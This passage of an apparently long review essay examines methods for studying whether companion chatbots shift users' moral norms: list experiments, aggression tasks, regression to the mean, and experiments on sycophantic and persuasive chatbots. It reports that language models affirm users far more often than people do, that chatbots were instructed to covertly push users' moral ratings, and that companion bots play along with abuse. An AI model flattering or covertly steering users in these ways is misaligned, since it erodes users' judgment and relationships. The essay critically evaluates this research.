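[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here π is the true share, V is the variance of the harmless count, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer. Blair and colleagues use typical values of V = 0.75 and C = 0.025. With π = 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.35, so nearly all the noise comes from the harmless items. For 2,000 people, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question. Giving everyone two different lists halves the variance, but it is still about seven times that of the direct question.

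The method also doesn't always keep people's answers private. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) notes that anyone who counts every item as true reveals that the sensitive one is true of them, as 20 people did in Kenya. Rinken and colleagues' *Response Error in a List Experiment* cites a growing number of papers about errors unrelated to hiding the truth.

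Whether the extra noise is worth accepting depends on how much people hide. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points in a sample of 1,000, or 3.9 points in a sample of 2,000. Their comparison of 264 list experiments with direct questions found almost no evidence that people hide prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation. It estimated that people overstate racial prejudice by about 4 points, with an interval that included zero. But *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019), which covers sensitive topics in general, found that people selected the sensitive item 8.9 points more often when the method hid their answer. *A New Version of the Item Count Technique for Asking Sensitive Questions*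 (Wolter, 2019) also reported higher estimates of hostility towards refugees from a related method than from direct questions, though only one of four differences was statistically significant.

For chatbot studies, the more serious problem is detecting differences between groups. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is at least about 20 points. An effect of d = 0.1, like the one in the worked example, would move a share of 50% to about 54%, and a list experiment would need some 50,000 people to detect it. A direct question in a private online survey is the better choice for most studies, even though respondents may still not answer candidly.

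### The noise-blast task

Aggression researchers have long tried to avoid the problem by observing behaviour, and their most common laboratory tool is the Competitive Reaction Time Task. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, trace it to a 1967 experiment by Taylor. Participants believed they were racing another person to react to a signal, and that the winner of each round would give the loser an electric shock. The strength of the shock they chose was the measure of aggression. Later versions replaced the shocks with blasts of noise, and participants usually set the volume, the duration or both. The opponent is fictitious, and a computer determines in advance who wins each round and how loud the opponent's blasts are.

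A typical version of the task has 25 rounds, so each participant produces up to 50 volume and duration settings, which researchers have to turn into a score. Some used only the first round, because later choices tend to follow the opponent's. Others averaged all rounds, separated wins from losses, multiplied volume by the square root or logarithm of duration, or counted the loudest settings. Elson and colleagues found at least 13 scores in the literature. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) reports that Elson later counted 157 scores across 130 publications, and that most of the scores were used only once.

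The result can depend on which scoring method researchers choose. Elson and colleagues applied the published scoring methods to their own data, including an experiment in which 84 people played a shooting game, either with a grenade launcher and gory deaths or with a toy gun that fired tennis balls.

| Score | Players of the violent version, compared with the others | p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loud settings (8–10) | chose more | < 0.001 |
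| Number of quiet settings (1–3) | chose more | 0.002 |
| Average volume | no significant difference | 0.074 |
| Average duration | no significant difference | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | no significant difference | 0.779 |

A researcher could use the same data to report that the violent game made people more aggressive, less aggressive or neither. Having many possible scores also makes false positives more likely. If 13 scores were independent and the game had no effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The real scores overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

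Defenders of the task reply that its flexibility lets researchers adapt it to different questions, and that there is little evidence that anyone has abused this flexibility. They also recommend preregistration, which means publicly recording hypotheses and planned analyses before anyone sees the data. Lobbestael and colleagues, who also criticize the scoring, report that participants' settings are internally consistent, increase with provocation and alcohol, and correlate with other measures of aggression. In data from 423 people, the settings fell into two groups, those chosen before the participant first received a blast and those chosen afterwards, so they propose averaging each group separately as a standard.

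*Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) offers further reassurance. It reanalysed data from 600 people and found that the links between aggression and personality traits varied only modestly from one score to another. But this doesn't fully answer Elson and colleagues, because media research depends on experiments that test the effects of brief exposure, such as a few minutes of play. Such exposure might affect only one or two scores, even though a trait like psychopathy may show up in almost any of them.

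Even a perfect score would leave doubts about what the task measures. In one of Elson and colleagues' experiments, the opponent's previous setting explained about a third of the variation in participants' choices, so much of the "aggression" may have been tit for tat. In *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, McCarthy and Elson (2018) add that ethics rules permit only very mild harm and that researchers rarely check whether participants believe they are causing any. A further problem for measuring moral norms is that the task cannot show whether a participant who sets loud blasts feels guilty about it or thinks it fair to retaliate.

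### Demand effects and changes in how people read the scale

Participants often work out what a study is about and adjust their answers to help or resist the researchers, which is called a demand effect. Someone who rates a manager again just after hearing a chatbot defend the manager's nepotism can easily guess the purpose. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers concluded from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot. It would be better to ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing. Researchers can also hide the important questions among unrelated ones, or ask them in what appears to be a separate survey.

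A different problem arises if the scale comes to mean something else to the people using it. Measurement invariance is the requirement that a given attitude produce the same answer in every group and at every date. In the usual model:

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

The intercept τ is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero, and the loading λ is how much the expected answer changes for each one-unit change in attitude. Comparing averages makes sense only if both stay the same.

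Suppose the man rates talking over women in meetings at 7 out of 9 for wrongness. He then spends a year on role-play with much crueller themes, and "extremely immoral" now makes him think of those. He now rates the same conduct at 6, so his τ has fallen by a point, although he dislikes the conduct as much as before and would still tell a friend to stop. Someone whose companion often talks about subtle forms of disrespect could instead give a higher rating with no change in attitude.

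Trauma researchers face a similar problem with translation. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies warns that researchers can't reliably compare PTSD between studies that use different translations of questionnaires unless they have good information about those translations.

The standard check is to fit the model to several questions and test whether τ and λ are equal across groups or dates. This works if only some questions have changed meaning. If respondents read the scale differently and every answer drops by a point as a result, the statistics look exactly as they would if attitudes had changed. Researchers can add scenarios that never came up in the chats, but a drop there could mean either a new reading of the scale or a general loosening of standards. Concrete questions help more, such as which of two acts is worse, or what the respondent would do if a friend behaved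 as described.

### A minimum set of outcomes

A study of whether companions shift moral norms could manage with four things.

A study needs one primary measure, scored by a rule preregistered before anyone sees the data. The average rating of perhaps a dozen scenarios about the conduct in question would do. The rule should cover details such as which careless respondents to exclude, because even these matter. Parsons, in *Exploring reliability heterogeneity with multiverse analyses*, processed data from cognitive tasks in 288 ways and found that the choices changed the reliability of the measures unpredictably. Researchers should publish the full spread of scores as well as the average.

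Perceived norms need separate questions from personal beliefs, preferably with payment for answers that match an outside group's. In one trial, a Rwandan radio drama changed listeners' perceptions of social norms but had little effect on their personal beliefs, a difference that a combined score would obscure.

At least one outcome should be a behavior. A plausible test of contempt towards women is to ask participants for written feedback on the work of a colleague who is randomly given a man's or a woman's name. Raters who don't know which participants used the companion then score the feedback for disrespect. The task is still artificial, but it is closer to the sister's complaint than a noise blast is.

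Finally, researchers should repeat the measures well after the assigned conversations have ended, because normalization is by definition lasting, and answers given straight after a chat may reflect mood or a wish to please. Teng and colleagues waited about two weeks, a reasonable minimum for a single session. After months of use the gap should be longer, and researchers need to know whether participants have gone back to the chatbot in the meantime. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a change is lasting or depends on continued use.

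## One-session experiments on what the chatbot says

Researchers can avoid selection bias by controlling what a chatbot says to each participant. Doing this for months is expensive, so experiments usually last a single session. Two experiments from 2026 are the most directly relevant to moral judgment. In one, a chatbot argued with people about how wrong certain acts were. In the other, a chatbot either took people's side in a personal conflict or told them they were in the wrong.

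### Arguing for strictness or leniency

Teng and colleagues tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 of whom answered again two weeks later. In each of eight rounds, participants rated how immoral an act was on the 9-point scale, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. They judged acts that people tend to rate near the middle of the scale, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the act, and in the other four, the control condition, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

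When the chatbot discussed the act, its aim depended on the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, for instance by mentioning irreversible harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to stay neutral in tone and never reveal which way it was pushing.

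| Condition | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later | Second rating expected without persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 4.03 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 7.04 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | little change |

The last column is a calculation explained below. The strictness row has fewer people because many participants never gave a rating below 5.

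Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued, by more than a point when it argued for strictness and about half a point when it argued for leniency. On average, participants still stayed on their original side of the midpoint. The chatbot argued against every first rating except the 5s, so it pushed people towards the middle of the scale and never further out. If the man in the invented case had rated talking over women in meetings at 3, this chatbot would have told him he was too lenient. The experiment therefore can't show whether a chatbot that agrees with a tolerant user makes him more tolerant.

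### Regression to the mean

Sorting acts by their first rating creates a statistical problem. A rating partly reflects a settled view and partly accidents, such as the participant's mood or a hasty reading. When someone rates an act unusually high, some of that height is usually accidental, so the next rating tends to be lower even if nothing has happened in between. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size is:

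expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

Here r is the correlation between people's ratings on the two occasions. First ratings in the experiment averaged about 6. If we assume r is 0.7, people who first rate an act at 7.5 will on average rate it at 6 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 7.05 the next time, even without any persuasion.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the actual averages. At r = 0.7, regression would explain almost 90% of the immediate fall in the leniency condition and about two thirds of the fall at two weeks. In the strictness condition, it would explain about two thirds of the immediate rise and somewhat over half of the rise at two weeks. At r = 0.5, it would explain nearly all of both two-week changes.

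The true r probably depends on the delay. Five minutes after their first answer, most people still remember it, so r should be close to 1 and regression should be slight. After two weeks they are less likely to remember, so regression is a much bigger threat to the claim that the effect lasted.

The steady ratings in the control condition don't rule out regression to the mean, because the control acts in the table are not sorted by first rating. However strong the regression is, the average of an unsorted set will look stable. Suppose people first rate half of these acts at 7.5 and half at 4.5. At r = 0.7, the second ratings will average 7.05 and 4.95. Both halves have moved by 0.45, but the overall average is still 6.

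The same problem affects the paper's overall measure, a "persuasion index" that divides the change in a rating by the first rating. Any movement towards the chatbot's goal counts as positive in the persuasion condition, whereas rises and falls cancel out in the control condition. The index averaged 0.087 straight after the persuasive chats and 0.158 two weeks later. At r = 0.7, regression to the mean alone would produce an index of 0.06 for an act first rated at 7.5, and 0.26 for one first rated at 3.2.

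Teng and colleagues checked for this problem in their supplement. They split the control acts at a first rating of 5 and compared each part with the matching persuasion condition, which is the right comparison. The immediate effect remained. Ratings changed after the persuasive chats but not after the neutral ones, both for leniency (p = 0.045) and for strictness (p = 0.008).

The check is less convincing for the two-week result. Between the immediate rating and the follow-up, ratings of control acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets shrank. The check does not compare the change from the first rating to the two-week rating in both sets, which would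 be needed to show that an effect lasted. For strictness, the two sets did not differ significantly in how they changed over the two weeks.

Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's arguments. Participants in the control condition never discussed the act, and thinking about an act for five minutes might change a person's rating regardless of what the chatbot argues. A better design would choose the direction at random for every act, so that the chatbot argues for raising an initial rating of 7.5 as often as for lowering it. Regression to the mean and reflection would then affect ratings equally whichever way the chatbot argued, so any difference between the two directions would come from its arguments.

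### Effect sizes and punishment

The paper reports very large effects, but some of its figures are inconsistent. The largest effect at follow-up is d = 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results. For the immediate persuasion index, it reports d = 0.181 and t = 3.514 for 51 people. A common formula for paired data (t divided by the square root of the number of people) gives d = 0.49 instead.

The abstract also describes the effects as growing stronger over two weeks. For strictness, d rises from 1.576 to 2.269. But dividing the change in ratings by the typical standard deviation of the two sets of ratings, which is closer to the ordinary Cohen's d, gives about 0.95 both immediately and two weeks later. The researchers also found no significant difference between the immediate and two-week ratings.

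Immediately after the chats, ratings of deserved punishment had moved slightly in the chatbot's direction (d = 0.305), but two weeks later the difference from the control condition had disappeared. When the researchers analyzed the two directions separately, arguing for leniency had no significant effect at any point, and arguing for strictness had a significant effect only at follow-up, when the average rating had risen from 3.23 to 4.25.

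Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect was weakest for punishment ratings because the chatbot's instructions targeted immorality and because punishment is a separate judgment. Regression to the mean may be another reason. The researchers sorted acts into groups by their immorality ratings, so chance variation in the punishment ratings had less influence on the grouping. That would make the punishment ratings less prone to regression.

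### Politically biased chatbots

An experiment on political opinions avoided both main design problems. Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, as Petrova (2025) describes in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. Because assignment was random, regression to the mean should have been similar in all three groups. The neutral group discussed the same topics as the other two.

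Participants gave their opinion on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. They also acted as a mayor dividing a budget between four services, and could revise it after discussing it with the chatbot. On both tasks, people tended to move towards the chatbot's politics, even when it opposed their own. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot gave less to education and more to public safety and veterans.

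This is better evidence than the Hong Kong study that what a chatbot says can change people's opinions within minutes. But the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views, and views about contempt for women are probably harder to change. They also measured only immediate effects.

In this experiment, about half of those who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias, yet they shifted as much as those who did not, so influence may not have to be hidden. Realising what the chatbot was doing might not have protected the Hong Kong participants either. Alternatively, those who noticed the bias may have shifted because of a demand effect.

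### Taking the user's side

In the invented case, contempt grew without any argument from the companion, so an experiment on affirmation is closer to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

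They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read one reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares people who received affirming replies with those who received critical ones.

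| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were clearly smaller for real conflicts. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a paragraph from Reddit, and have usually made up their minds already. But one study used a live chat and the others a single reply, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the conflict being real. The last row is still the best starting point for predicting what happens to actual users.

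Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, which is slightly closer to real behaviour than a rating. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Neither making the reply sound warm and human nor telling participants that a person had written it changed its effect on either rating. Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who thought its source was objective. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the effect of affirmation.

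None of these outcomes measures a moral norm. The ratings show how people applied their standards to their own behaviour in one conflict, and those standards may not have changed. A man can still believe that it is wrong to belittle a colleague while becoming surer that he didn't do it. Repeatedly excusing oneself might eventually loosen a standard, but the experiments did not test that. Asking participants to also rate a few strangers who behaved in the same way would have helped to distinguish a change in their standards from a change in how they judged themselves.

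### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison chatbot matters as much as the outcome. According to the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment had no group with a neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot.

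The percentages in the table imply that people in the live experiment rated themselves at about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism. The experiment doesn't show how they would have rated themselves without talking to a chatbot, so affirmation may have raised the ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this missing baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

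*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm when it compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, though it measured different outcomes. In this preregistered study, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and Lee co-wrote both papers, so the two results don't come from opposing research groups.

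Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. Judging from the confidence intervals, the effects in real conflicts were roughly d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. With 1,099 people split evenly between two chatbots, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.17, so it would probably have found effects as large as those in real conflicts but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

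The difference may come from the comparison chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues made theirs neutral by using a second model call to remove any validating language. It may also come from the outcomes measured, since people can become surer that they were right without blaming the other person more. A study that used affirming, neutral and critical chatbots and asked both sets of questions could settle this.

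Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, criticise the earlier experiments for not showing the effect of AI advice compared with no AI. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger and contributing to a public good. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or, in the group without a chatbot, went straight to the decision.

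The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people significantly further apart than no chat did. The results for moral decisions did not differ significantly from those for other decisions.

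This is evidence against the prediction that affirmed users move further in the direction they already leaned, at least over a single conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected users to move apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot still supplies facts and counterarguments, and that users who expect flattery discount it. That fits the finding that affirmation had more effect on people who believed its source was objective. But the chats concerned decisions on which a chatbot has useful information, such as how to invest. A man who complains to his companion chatbot about his ex-girlfriend may get sympathy but no new facts.

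### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer generations have since overtaken them. More recently, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The deliberately sycophantic chatbot in their experiment was much more sycophantic than anything on the market.

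These results suggest that the problem has not been getting worse, but they are counts of supporting arguments in first replies about economic decisions. They don't show whether today's models would still side with Reddit posters in half of the cases where other people judged the poster to be in the wrong.

How much sycophancy is excessive also depends on the human behavior used for comparison. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a comment in Science, Meng accepts that the experiments established a causal link but questions their methods. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng doubts that highly rated online comments reflect how people treat each other in real life, since humans flatter too. In their response to Meng, Cheng and colleagues say they chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. They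 add that friends might have been more or less supportive than strangers.

This dispute affects the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, but not the experiments, which assigned replies at random. It also matters for judging how much the man's chatbot companion changed, because it has added little if his friends would have sympathised just as readily.

### From one conversation to a year

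With random assignment, even a single session can show that what a chatbot says changes users' views. Fisher and colleagues showed this for political opinions, and Cheng and colleagues for people's judgments of their own conduct. How much such effects add up over a year depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next conversation, which researchers can't measure in a single session unless they follow up with participants.

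Suppose each conversation shifts a rating by δ points and a share ρ of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After n conversations the total shift is:

total = δ × (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

If δ is 0.1 points on the 9-point scale and the man talks to his companion on 200 evenings, the total shift is 0.2 points when half of it remains from one day to the next, 1 point when 90% remains, and 4.9 points when 98% remains. At the end of the first session, the measured shift would be 0.1 points in all three cases.

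A two-week follow-up could help tell them apart. With no further chats, almost none of the first shift would remain by then if half of it survived each day, about 23% if 90% survived, and 75% if 98% survived. This is why the missing comparison in the Hong Kong study matters so much. The formula also assumes that every conversation has the same effect, but users might tire of hearing the same thing, or come to trust the companion more.

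Some evidence suggests that one conversation with a chatbot can have lasting effects, but it concerns beliefs about facts. Teng and colleagues cite a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal has issued an expression of concern over inconsistencies in the data and the screening of participants. The researchers say a reanalysis supports the original findings, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced them in two experiments. Even if the findings hold, they may not extend to moral attitudes such as contempt, which evidence can't refute in the way it can refute a conspiracy theory.

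Experiments with assigned conversations also don't let people choose whether to keep talking or which chatbot to use. In the live experiment, people had to spend up to eight turns discussing their conflict with a chatbot that condemned them, whereas at home they could close the app or switch to another. The researchers had also screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited because those people could not recall a conflict close enough to one of four examples.

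Many people prefer a chatbot that affirms them, but perhaps only up to a point. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic.

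People who choose an affirming chatbot may also respond to it differently from people who would rather have one that argues with them. If so, the average effect across all participants in an experiment could overstate or understate the effect on actual users. Researchers could test this by asking participants which chatbot they prefer, assigning one at random, and estimating the effect separately for those who preferred the affirming one.

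## Whether habits with a machine carry over to people

Suppose the man in the invented case also bosses his companion around and insults it. The rehearsal route, or carry-over hypothesis, predicts that a year of this will make him treat people the same way.

One rival view is that users keep the contexts apart, much as someone can swear at a car and stay polite to the passengers. The man's conduct at work would then stay the same. The other is that the machine is a harmless outlet. Venting at it would leave him with less anger for his colleagues, and he would treat them better than he otherwise would have.

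*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that insulting an assistant is a problem only if it hurts someone else or leads users to treat real people the same way, and it describes the evidence for such carry-over as unclear. It accepts, however, that sexism towards AI could foster a sexist culture in some circumstances.

The norm leakage paper by Gu and colleagues states the opposing view most fully. For three decades, researchers have held that people bring their manners from human conversation to computers. Gu and colleagues propose that people now also bring habits from chatbots to human conversation. A user types a curt command, the chatbot complies as readily as it would with a polite one, and the user learns that courtesy makes no difference. Sycophancy makes this worse because the chatbot rarely resists or asks the user to justify anything. Someone used to that may get frustrated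 when a colleague does.

Gu and colleagues call it an open question whether such expectations spread to human relationships, and for whom. They add that messaging apps were already making people brief and direct, so a general decline in courtesy wouldn't show that chatbots were the cause. Their theory is also mainly about curtness, whereas critics of companion chatbots worry more about cruelty. The two can occur separately, since a man could become brusque with everyone and still think it wrong to belittle women.

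### How people treat chatbots

Users are usually curt with chatbots and rarely openly hostile, at least in working conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations and rated 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening language, and 5.6% as polite. Only 0.9% were rude, which included condescension as well as hostile or demeaning language. Nearly everyone who uses AI is exposed to the risk if curtness carries over to people, but the risk is concentrated in a small group if only insults do.

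People may behave differently with companion chatbots. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used an automatic moderation tool to find the first harmful message in each companion dialogue. That message usually came from the user, and the chatbots tended to play along afterwards. Some users therefore practise abuse on chatbots that play along, but chat logs don't show how those users treat people.

There is some evidence that people who abuse machines are also abusive elsewhere. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) compared people's tweets at two robots with Twitter accounts, Bina48 and Sophia, with 50 of each person's other tweets from around the same time. Those who were aggressive towards the robots tended to be aggressive in general. The sample was small, since 2,000 tweets at 50 per person implies 40 people. A general tendency to insult others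 explains the result at least as well as a habit picked up from insulting robots. The result also gives little support to the idea that people keep their hostility for machines.

### Being demanding or hostile towards a machine

Experiments can separate the effects of chatbot use from differences in who chooses to use chatbots. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with a total of 1,261 participants. Each participant worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo, for a chance at a $25 bonus. The partner was always GPT-4, but half of the participants believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor.

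Participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower, with d = 0.24 in the first study. In the second, d was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when they didn't. At d = 0.24, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a lower rating than one from the other group about 57% of the time.

Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from both groups equally funny, so the difference did not arise because the AI group had seen better jokes. The AI group was also no more likely than the other group to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

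It is less clear that a habit carried over. Participants were more demanding towards the supposed AI and treated it more as a tool, but they were no less polite to it. The studies randomly assigned what participants believed about their partner, but not how demanding they were, so the belief could have separately caused both the demanding manner and the harsh rating. The studies also had no group that worked alone, so it is unclear whether talking to an AI made people harsher or talking to Alex made them kinder. Either effect would be a concern for someone whose companion replaces human company, but only the first would matter for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

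In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) assigned how participants treated a chatbot, so their experiment is the closest of these to a test of insulting one. They asked 200 Americans with supervisory jobs to improve ChatGPT's answers on two tasks. Depending on the group, participants praised the chatbot, expressed anger at it, told it to be ashamed of its work, or stayed neutral. They then replied to an email from an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a testing step before a product release. To catch people who let AI write the reply, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", which appeared in 19 replies.

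Two raters who didn't know which group each email came from scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had shamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility, compared with 1.21 from those who had praised it. The shaming group's emails also expressed more disappointment (2.78 compared with 1.61). The difference in hostility is large, at about d = 0.8 based on the reported standard deviations.

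The true effect is probably smaller, because with about 38 people in each group, only a large difference, of roughly 0.45 or more, would have reached significance. The significant differences were all between the shaming and praising groups, so shaming may have made people harsher or praising may have made them gentler. The results don't show that either group differed from the neutral one. A demand effect is also possible, since participants had just followed an instruction to scold.

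The study also does not test the outlet view, because its participants were acting on instructions and had no anger of their own to vent. Testing that view would require people who were already angry, only some of whom could vent at a machine.

### Learning from how the machine behaves

People may also pick up habits from how the machine behaves. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the participant's last move (tit for tat). Some participants were told the partner was a bot, and others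 that it was a person. Everyone then played ten rounds with a real person.

The partner's strategy affected how participants treated the next person. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating were 1.93 times as high after playing against tit for tat as after playing against a random partner, enough to raise a 50% chance of cooperating to about 66%. After a partner that always cooperated, the odds were 1.60 times as high. Both increases faded within about five rounds. Participants whose partner had always defected started out as cooperative as the random group but became less so as the rounds went on. None of these effects depended significantly on whether participants thought the partner was a bot or a person.

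This is some evidence against the idea that a compliant machine makes its user treat other people worse. A program that cooperates whatever the player does is about as compliant as a partner can be, and participants did exploit it more when they thought it was a bot. Yet they treated the next person no worse than participants who had met a random partner did, and if anything better. However, a program that makes one of two moves is very different from a companion that puts up with insults.

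The bot label had a separate effect. People who thought they had played a bot later cooperated less with a human, with an odds ratio of 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time, these ratios correspond to cooperating about 32% and 43% of the time. The first result is less reliable because people who thought they had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that the real person was a bot. This difference in suspicion disappeared in the second experiment, when the researchers changed how they paired people.

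These odds ratios adjust for how participants behaved in the first ten rounds. If defecting against a bot trains people to defect, the effect should pass through that earlier behaviour, and the adjustment would remove much of it. The remaining effect therefore points to something other than rehearsal. Harrell and Traeger suggest empathy as an explanation. People felt less empathy towards a supposed bot, and this statistically accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. But the researchers didn't vary empathy directly, so other differences between people could explain the link.

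In experiments reported in *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), either an AI or a person gave participants an unfair share of money or work. Participants could then punish a different person for being selfish, at a cost to themselves.

| Experiment | People | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
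| 2b, a year after its release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with unfairness over time and punishment over real money | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

Punishment was much more common from experiment 2a onwards, probably because the researchers had added a fair player to the game. The gap between the two groups appeared every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people blame an AI less for being unfair, and so feel less desire to see injustice punished.

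Of all these outcomes, paying to punish a wrongdoer is the closest to a moral norm. But as Harrell and Traeger point out, Zhang and colleagues had no comparison with an AI that behaved neutrally or well. Their results could therefore mean that an unfair AI doesn't change people's willingness to punish, while an unfair human makes them angry enough to punish the next offender. Companion chatbots also tend to be too accommodating rather than unfair.

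Being treated well by a machine might also affect how people treat others. Che, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Spillover of Empathy*, registered a trial in which people talk for ten minutes to either a more empathetic or a less empathetic chatbot and then get a chance to help others. If people help more after talking to the more empathetic one, that would suggest that the same companion could improve some kinds of conduct while worsening others.

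### Seeing people as less human

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) propose a process that could affect even polite users, who are not practising rudeness. They suggest that when a machine seems to have feelings, people mentally place it closer to humans but still think it has less of a mind, which shifts their idea of people down towards the machine.

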